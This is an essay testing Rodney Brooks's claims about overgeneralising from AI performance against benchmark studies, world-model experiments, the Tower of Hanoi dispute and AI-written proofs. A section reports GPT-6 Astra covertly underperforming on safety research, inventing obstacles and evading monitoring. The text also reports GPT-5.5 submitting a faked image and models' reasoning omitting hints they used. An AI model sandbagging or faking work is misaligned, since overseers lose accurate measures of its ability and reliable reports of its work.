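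Even when nothing has inflated it, a high correlation shows only which models will do better than others, not whether any of them will do well. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam and 2%, 4% and 6% on real projects. The correlation is perfect, but the best model still fails 94% of the projects. Brooks's inference is about whether a system will succeed, so the factor studies alone can't show that it is right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address this by also placing each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale as the models' ability. They found that one number per model predicted scores well, although some models were better in one field and worse in another than that number predicted.

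### Evidence that abilities come apart

Before Brooks's 2025 essay, the cognitive scientists Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues had distinguished two kinds of competence in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and an understanding of other people. Largely separate networks in the human brain support the two, and some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess. Mahowald and colleagues judged that models of the time were close to people in formal competence but patchy in functional competence. That assessment is now dated, particularly on reasoning, but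 the distinction explains why a model's command of grammar is poor evidence of its judgement.

A model can also pass a test that would demonstrate understanding of a concept in a person, but misapply the same concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates two rhymes. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, then correctly classified the word as not rhyming.

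Mancoridis and colleagues had found that models often failed to use concepts they had just defined correctly. The cause might be a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or conflicting ideas of it. To find out which, they asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked it in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each model's answers conflicted about 30% of the time.

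The researchers concluded that incoherence was a large part of the problem, but their figures show this only for some models. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 0.04 on incoherence, meaning that it rarely disagreed with itself about its own examples. Yet it failed 39% of the time when producing examples of concepts it had defined correctly, and 52% of the time when editing them.

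Mancoridis and colleagues made their test stricter by requiring several correct judgements about examples as well as a correct definition. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to answer all of ten further questions correctly. However, even a model that is right 90% of the time would usually get at least one of the ten wrong.

Their automated test is less convincing. A model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. In other trials it wrote a deliberately wrong answer and graded that. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, which the researchers describe as a lower bound on misunderstanding. But the new questions may be harder than the original, and people also make slips. In one example, a model that had correctly answered a question about second cousins wrote one about two people whose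 great-grandfathers were brothers, a question that would make many people who understand cousins hesitate. The model gave the right answer (third cousins) but did not accept it when grading.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions that required the same steps. The researchers also added irrelevant details, such as that a few of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and some models subtracted the small kiwis. Solving the original problem was therefore weaker evidence that a model could solve similar ones than it would be for a pupil who had worked out the method. Like the potemkin results, though, these figures describe older models.

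### Real work

The most relevant evidence for a prediction about jobs comes from giving AI agents whole paid projects. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the projects came from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and took a professional a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each result with the professional's work. The score is the percentage of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

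The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in July 2026. That November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models do not account for all of this rise. According to 新智元, a second agent in the July round played a demanding client, checked each file against the brief and sent faulty work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. This makes it harder to infer from a model's score what a customer will get, because the same model may do worse work without the second agent or on a smaller budget.

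The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human reviewers with AI ones. It had calibrated the AI reviewers on the work of older models, but they gave the newer GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the model itself. The AI reviewers' success on older models' work did not predict success on a task that seemed almost identical. The time a professional needed for a project was not a good guide to whether an agent could do it, either.

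OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents in the company's own laboratory completed without help 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

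Agents' success rate was 54 percentage points lower on inference code than on monitoring training runs, so someone who had watched an agent monitor a run well would have been wrong to expect similar results on inference code. Both tasks belong to the same profession, and an engineer who could do one might well be able to do the other. The comparison has two limits. Inference code may also be harder for people, which would explain some of the gap, and the rates apply to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably because they thought an agent had a chance.

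Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the best two models averaged 65% of the available marks, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They suggest that models look more capable on benchmarks partly because designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and because developers sometimes train for the test. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

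An agent can earn high partial marks on projects it fails to complete. If a project has ten requirements and the agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, with independent errors, it meets all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the client has to reject most of its projects. A person would often notice such errors and fix them before delivery, and the Remote Labor Index included a critic to imitate this step.

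### How far to extrapolate

When a leading model correctly answers a text question about a subject that people have written a lot about, that is now reasonable evidence that it can answer other such questions of similar difficulty. These include Brooks's Frisbee questions and much ordinary factual work. The evidence is weaker for questions that contain a misleading detail, and users should still check any answer they will act on.

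Scores from a wide set of benchmarks are a good basis for choosing between models, especially models released at different times. They predict results fairly well even on benchmarks that resemble real work. They do not give the probability that the chosen model will complete a particular project. A buyer who needs that number has to test the model on a sample of similar projects, with the same tools and budget it will have in use.

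An agent's success in one kind of work is still a poor guide to its success in another. The correlations between groups of agent tasks are modest, and OpenAI's rates differ threefold within one laboratory. A manager whose agent has monitored several training runs well can reasonably give it more to monitor, but should check how agents have done on inference code before giving it that work.

Brooks's complaint about white-collar work was therefore sound when he made it. Five months after his essay, the best agent could complete one freelance project in forty, although the models behind such agents could write fluently about all of them. Even with the completion rate now at 41.3%, a model's fluency does not show that it can do a given job. But the expectation that a fluent model will also be useful at paid work is much less inflated than it was in May 2025.

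## Inferring inability from a machine's mistakes

Brooks warned against crediting a machine with too much after it succeeds. People can make the opposite mistake after it fails. Suppose a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, and a user decides that it can't count. The reasoning has the same form as the inference Brooks attacked:

1. The machine failed at task A.
2. People who fail at A usually lack ability X.
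3. So the machine probably lacks X.

Inferring inability from a machine's mistake also relies on a premise about people. An adult who can't count the letters in "strawberry" probably can't count or can't spell. A language model receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters. It may miscount the letters for that reason and still count other things well.

Predicting words well can require working something out, such as the answer to 17 × 24. This weakens another argument that the machine can't reason, which some people base on how it was built. They say that engineers trained it to predict words, and that predicting words isn't reasoning.

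### Chomsky's distinction and fair tests

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky used "competence" for what speakers know about their language and "performance" for how they use it on a particular occasion. Because their memory and attention are limited, native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" and lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, although they know the rules involved. Brooks worried about performance that suggests more competence than a machine has, but performance in Chomsky's sense can also show less than the speaker knows.

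In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers should apply Chomsky's distinction to machines, as psychologists already do to infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall. They may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

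Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, one of which is to give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a network label it a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

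Researchers can also test people under the same limits as the machine. One network labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from labels on the same list agreed with such networks more often than they would have by chance.

The third way is to adapt the task separately to people and machines. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but they suddenly fail when the piece shrinks below a critical size. Networks seemed to get worse gradually, but the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When others chose pieces by testing networks, the networks also failed suddenly.

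One failure survived these checks. Nine image networks could hardly tell whether two shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples to learn the rule, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone took this as good evidence of a real difference between people and networks of that design. The result is weak evidence about today's language models, which have a different design.

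The human performance that machines are compared with also has to be realistic. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) warns of "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines and animals against an inflated idea of what people can do.

Chomsky's distinction can become an excuse, since a machine's defenders can blame any failure on some obstacle. To be credible, they have to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the machine then succeeds.

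### Brooks's case against language models

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Brooks wrote in *What Will Transformers Transform?* that such a model "cannot reason, and it has no model of the world". He thought it had only correlations between words in web text. In one of his examples, a table didn't fit in a car "because it was too small". Asked what was too small, ChatGPT answered that the table was, then agreed that a smaller car might help. Brooks also predicted that any originality would have to come from another kind of engine attached to the model.

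That spring he repeated the argument in an interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. According to Tangermann's *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*, Brooks said that language models are good at imitating the sound of an answer, which does not make the answer right. When he used one for obscure programming problems, it was completely wrong half the time, and he could spend two or three hours following a bad hint.

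Brooks did admit to some surprise. According to KOAA's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI intelligence is overrated*, he thought the models' success showed how much of human language is rote. He may be right, but he treats the models' failures as evidence about the models while taking their successes as evidence about language, so no success with language could count in a model's favour.

Brooks has described one of ChatGPT's failures in two ways. He was moving a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to a Mac with Apple's new M1 chip, and he asked ChatGPT how to make newly written instructions executable. In March 2023 he wrote that its explanation was completely accurate for the older type of Mac and completely wrong for the M1. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he recalled that it had told him to use library calls that did not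 exist, with names that fitted Apple's style. Both may have happened. The invented calls fit his view that the model only produces what sounds right, but the 2023 account fits it less well, because the answer contained correct technical knowledge about the wrong machine.

In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks repeats that language models have learned "not facts about the world" but a probability distribution over the next word. He also says that coding assistants have improved rapidly over the previous year or so and no longer give programmers the sort of trouble ChatGPT gave him. He calls this real progress in a narrow field. He credits "boxing in", mechanisms around a model that restrict what it can say and do, and doubts that more training necessarily helps.

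Brooks claims that a language model contains only statistics about words and no model of what the words describe. He also claims that its answers are often wrong and that people should not rely on them unchecked. The second claim was well supported in 2023, and lawyers have since filed briefs citing precedents that a chatbot invented. But it doesn't establish the first, because a system that does model what words describe can still make mistakes.

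Coding assistants make the mechanism claim harder to defend. They are still language models, with further training and tools for running the code they write. Those tools can reject programs that fail a test, so boxing in explains why fewer bad programs reach the user, but it doesn't explain how the model writes programs that pass.

Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, a blog post about the interview, reached a more careful conclusion. Its author had ChatGPT write a passable student paragraph on a theory of management, and then a description of fieldwork that nobody had done. A student who wrote these would presumably have read the theory. The author decided to judge students only by writing they had produced offline. Knowing how ChatGPT works removed a reason to infer wider abilities from its prose, but gave no reason to think it lacked them.

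### Do the networks model what the text describes?

"World model" has several meanings. Here it means a pattern of activity inside a network that tracks the state of whatever the text describes and that the network uses to produce its output. Researchers can look for such patterns directly.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. On games generated at random, its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 times. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to identify the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

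A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity to represent a board with one disc flipped. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that it represented the board internally and used that representation, although it was trained only to predict the next item in a list.

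Othello is far simpler than the world, but researchers have done similar experiments on commercial language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas in the steps leading to the model's answer, Austin. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. At least in this case, then, the model had combined two facts. The researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

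Other experiments show how incomplete internal models can be. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

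A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a wrong law of gravity, which changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They also found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. The patchy sums reported in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) fit the same pattern. A network may learn only as much about the underlying system as its predictions require.

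So Brooks was wrong that training on sequences yields only correlations between symbols. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that the internal models are partial and may fail when circumstances change. He also wrote that a language model has no way to connect its words to physical things, which would matter if it had to control a robot. The Othello and Dallas experiments don't test this claim, because the networks received only symbols.

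### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* a failure in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They gave the models four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

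In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of counters swap places, and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain point both kinds solved almost nothing. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point they also wrote less working as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of room left. The models failed at about the same point even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt. The researchers concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that generalise.

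Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that Apple had scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short, and quoted one that had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded nearly every time, although there were too few trials for firm statistics.

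The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Apple's researchers dropped those puzzles from a revised version. They replied that most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, a move takes about 10 tokens, so the 255-move solution for 8 disks takes about 2,550, and the models' limit was 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models had stopped too early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40, so stopping early doesn't by itself explain the typical failure.

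The short program doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that a model can state the method, but many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so the model may have recalled one. Apple's researchers compared using a program to using software in an exam on integration by hand. That comparison is fair for a test of carrying out steps, but less fair for a test of whether the model can solve problems at all, because choosing a good tool is part of solving them.

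Other researchers removed the suspected obstacles one at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. It still struggled at about 8 disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, Gemini succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little difficulty with the small puzzles that the models Apple tested had failed, so that failure was specific to certain models. Gemini struggled most with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, a combination with few solutions.

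*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's performance collapsed just as early when it was shown the state of the puzzle after every move. Losing track of the disks therefore probably does not explain the collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation for failures on long, repetitive tasks. At each step, a model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many similar ones. They suggest that it does so slightly inaccurately, that the inaccuracies add up, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a rate of internal noise, and *q*, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

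accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* × *c*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001, a figure chosen only for illustration, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. A graph of these results could look like the edge of an ability, yet the noise rate is the same throughout.

The formula fitted most results from about 200,000 prompts across three models and eight tasks, but it failed completely on one task. The fit is only moderate evidence for the explanation, because many formulas with two adjustable numbers can fit a falling curve, and a version that assumed the errors were unrelated fitted about as well. Apple's researchers had found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose its most probable token. That result rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, but not noise inside the network.

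If small errors are the obstacle, correcting them should restore performance. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this with 20 disks, which need 1,048,575 moves. Their system made a separate request for each move, threw out answers with signs of trouble, such as a bad format, and repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

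1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* at 99%, a model without voting would almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 34% chance of finishing all the moves without a mistake. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. The real system finished without an error, and the researchers found that fairly small models without reasoning training were good enough.

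This shows that models could carry out single moves accurately enough to build a perfect solution from them, but not that a model would have organised the work that way. The researchers fixed the steps in advance and tested execution, whereas Gemini had to plan several moves at once from the middle of a puzzle. That may be why working in short stages helped in one experiment and not in the other.

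Apple's experiments are therefore good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out a long, exact procedure in one attempt. They are poor evidence that the models could not reason, because small errors in an otherwise correct method can produce the same failure. Apple's researchers also reported no human scores on the puzzles, and many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake writing out 255 moves.

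### Proofs that a computer can check

If a language model could produce only what an answer should sound like, it should do badly at proving new theorems, because even one plausible but false step invalidates a proof. Proof checkers such as Lean make this test strict. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results, so persuasive wording has no effect. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about.

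Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with versions for Lean. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

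The next day OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that any two corners of a high-dimensional many-sided shape are joined by a short path along its edges. The disproof also passed a check in Lean, according to Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI in November.

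Brooks could answer that a proof checker is exactly the kind of box he recommends, but a checker only accepts or rejects what it is given. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each has ten plausible continuations, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, far too many to try, so something has to suggest promising steps much more often than chance would. Brooks might say that the systems contain another engine that supplies the originality, as he predicted in 2023. If so, his claim about bare language models may still hold, but it is no longer a guide to what the products built on them can do.

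The proofs do not refute other parts of Brooks's case. They are not evidence about robots, because mathematics needs no contact with physical objects. They also do not show that a model's unchecked answers are reliable. The best agent still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### A model that did less than it could

The stated purpose of a task can affect a model's performance, as can the test's format and the task's length. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen its model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research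 to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The tasks were matched, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra only on the safety version would have underestimated its ability by more than a third. Even 16% may be too low, since nobody knows whether the other version brought out everything the model could do.

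OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards completed tasks. It did not find the exact cause. The company thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. A refusal would also have been easier to interpret, because testers can see it. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. A tester who sees a low score on a sensitive task should therefore give the model the same task with a different stated purpose before concluding that it lacks the ability.

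## Words that carry several meanings at once

Some of the disagreement over whether language models can reason is about the word "reason". In the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, a model could fail Apple's test, which required it to list every move, and pass Lawsen's, which accepted a short program. Both sides described the result as being about reasoning. Brooks's fourth error arises from words like this. People hear that a machine can "learn" or "read", which is true in one sense of the word, and expect it to have abilities that only another sense implies.

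### Minsky's suitcase and McDermott's complaint

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, compared words for the human mind to suitcases. In the interview *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, Minsky (1998) said that most of these words, including "consciousness", "learning" and "memory", are jumbles of different ideas. He was attacking philosophers who held that consciousness is a single thing that science can't break down or explain. Minsky thought "consciousness" covered perhaps 40 or 50 mechanisms, and that it seemed mysterious because people wanted one explanation for all of them.

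Minsky (2005), in *Part IV. Consciousness*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, showed how to unpack the word "consciousness". A woman called Joan is crossing a road when she hears a car. She hesitates, runs, and later thinks about the risk she took with an injured knee. Minsky listed 27 things she did, rather than asking how conscious she was. They included recognising the sound, imagining what might happen and choosing what to do. He wanted to explain each separately, and to design machines that could do the same things.

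Minsky's purpose was almost the opposite of Brooks's. Minsky unpacked "consciousness" to make machine minds look more achievable, by turning a mystery into a list of jobs that engineers could start on. Brooks unpacks words to make existing machines look less advanced, since doing one job on the list doesn't mean a machine can do the others. The two uses are compatible. Brooks expected that some of these words would eventually apply to machines, and that people would then overgeneralise again.

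Researchers can also mislead themselves with the names they choose. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about "wishful mnemonics", the flattering names that AI programmers gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what they still have to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 performed some part of understanding. According to Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, McDermott thought that hacker culture and the need to explore weird ideas had crippled the field's self-discipline.

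Forty-five years later, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that the habit persisted. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she quotes an IBM executive who said that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's healthcare texts in seconds. She adds that the names of benchmarks can also mislead people. Programs had beaten human scores on tests named after question answering, reading comprehension and language understanding, and journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading. But the tests covered only limited versions of those skills, and programs could score well on many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

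Mitchell's assessment of machine reading is now dated, because current language models can answer detailed questions about a long document they have never processed. Her warning about names still applies to any new test. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records her view that analogy is natural and central to intelligence, but that careless analogies between machines and people lead people to credit AI with too much.

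### "Learning", line by line

Brooks's main example is "learning". He pointed out that learning to use chopsticks is a very different experience from learning a tune, and learning to write code is very different from learning one's way around a city. In *Machine Learning Explained*, he made the same point about learning to ride a bicycle and learning ancient Latin. He thought people surely use different mechanisms for different kinds of learning.

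Machine learning is different again. The IBM engineer Arthur Samuel introduced the phrase in 1959 for a program that got better at draughts. He argued that people would call the same behaviour learning if they saw it in a person or an animal. Brooks did not dispute this, but he compared "learning" to "fly", a word that covers different abilities in people and birds. People can fly a quarter of the way around the world in less than a day, which no bird can do, but they can't flap up into a tree for shade.

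Donald Michie's matchbox machine for noughts and crosses illustrates the difference. An adult can teach a child to complete a row of three if possible and otherwise to block the opponent's. In Brooks's simulations, a player who followed those two rules and otherwise moved at random won 86% of games against an opponent who always moved at random. The matchboxes needed about 4,000 games to reach that level against the same opponent.

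In June 2017 Brooks asked AlphaGo's makers how the program would have done if the tournament had switched from the usual 19-by-19 board to a 29-by-29 one. They laughed and told him that even an 18-by-18 board would have defeated it. Someone who had heard only that AlphaGo had learned Go might have reasoned like this:

1. AlphaGo has *learned* Go well enough to beat the human champion.
2. Anyone who has *learned* Go that well can adapt to a slightly smaller board.
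3. So AlphaGo can adapt to a slightly smaller board.

The argument makes the mistake logicians call equivocation, because "learned" changes meaning between lines 1 and 2. In line 1, it means that a training procedure adjusted the program's parameters until it won more games on one size of board. In line 2, it means that a person has acquired ideas, such as how to surround a group of stones, that apply to a board of any size. Lines 1 and 2 are both true when read this way, but line 3 follows only if "learned" means the same thing in both. Using the training sense in both makes line 2 false, and using the human sense in both makes line 1 false.

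McDermott's renaming trick is a quick way to detect this error. If line 1 reads only "AlphaGo has done G0034", nobody has reason to think that things which do G0034 can cope with a new board. The trick also separates this error, Brooks's fourth, from his third. In the fourth, a shared word makes a fact about people look like a fact about the machine. The third needs no ambiguous word, since a person can overestimate a dancing robot after watching a silent video.

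The conclusion in line 3 was false for AlphaGo, but not for machine learning in general. KataGo, a Go program from 2019, trained on boards of many sizes and can play on all of them.

Language models have added new senses of "learning". During training, their parameters change. Within a conversation, a model can pick up an invented notation from a few examples and use it correctly, although no parameter changes. Some products save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. Suppose a manager corrects a chatbot on Monday, and it handles the next ten cases properly. The manager may say that it has learned the rule and expect it to follow the rule in a new conversation on Tuesday. That would be reasonable to expect of an employee, but with the chatbot it depends on whether the product saved a note.

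### "Understanding" and "knowing"

In October 2018, thirty researchers from fields including AI, psychology and philosophy met at the Santa Fe Institute to discuss what machines understand. Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, reports that they listed what accompanies understanding in people and animals but did not propose a definition. The list included a basic grasp of how objects behave, the ability to apply an idea in a new situation, models of cause and effect, and awareness of one's own thinking. The researchers also discussed whether understanding needs a body.

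One participant suggested a test of whether a machine understands the word "jump". The machine would have to jump when told to, point out who else was jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling and jump gently near people. A current language model that accepts images can point out who is jumping and explain why a low ceiling matters, but without a body it can't attempt the rest. For most purposes, these results are more useful than a yes-or-no answer about whether the model understands jumping.

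Tests of understanding can be ambiguous too. In 2011 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed questions in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Brooks's example of the table that didn't fit in the car "because it was too small" is one. The designers wanted to rule out what they called cheap tricks, but programs later did well by exploiting subtle patterns in the wording. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues then built a larger set, WinoGrande, and removed many of those patterns. The best programs of 2019 scored 79% on it, compared with 94% for people. This was good evidence that the earlier scores had exaggerated what those programs could do.

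The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has examined the word "know". It does no harm to say that a watch doesn't know the clocks have changed, because nobody then tries to reason with the watch. The word is riskier when applied to language models. Shanahan thinks the network behind a chatbot does not, on its own, know that Burundi is south of Rwanda, even though it is natural to say so when the chatbot gives the same answer as a person. His reason is that the network only models which words are likely to follow others and cannot check a sentence against anything outside the text. He thinks "belief" becomes more appropriate as developers connect the network to tools, cameras or robot bodies.

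Shanahan's proposal is useful because it gives people something to check. A coding agent meets part of his standard when it runs a program, finds that its first diagnosis of a bug was wrong and tries another. But other people may reasonably use "know" for any internal state that tracks a fact and guides the answer. They could cite the Anthropic experiment in which researchers replaced Texas with California inside a model and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Shanahan could accept that result and still not say that the model "knows" the capital. A user deciding whether to trust the model's answers about geography needs its error rate, which neither definition provides.

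### "Reasoning" and "agent"

A system can be called a "reasoning model" even if some of the steps it writes out are invalid or did not produce its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written steps mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

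A bank might read a model's working to find out why the model recommended refusing a loan. The bank would be assuming that this "reasoning" is what actually caused the recommendation, and the experiment gives it reason to doubt that. A model whose working is an incomplete record may still be able to reason in another sense, by reaching conclusions that follow from its premises. The proofs that passed in Lean are strong evidence that some models can.

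Developers mostly use "agent" for an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools. In reinforcement learning, the word covers anything that chooses actions and receives rewards, including Michie's matchboxes. Brooks used it in a stricter sense in 2017, when he described horses as autonomous agents with desires and a continuing existence. He also disliked the phrase "an AI" because it suggests that every AI program is a being of that kind. A coding agent fits the developers' definition, but that does not mean it wants anything once the task is over.

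Lawyers use "agent" in yet another sense, to mean one who acts on someone else's behalf. A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, including the chatbot. The tribunal decided in 2024 that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

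### "World model"

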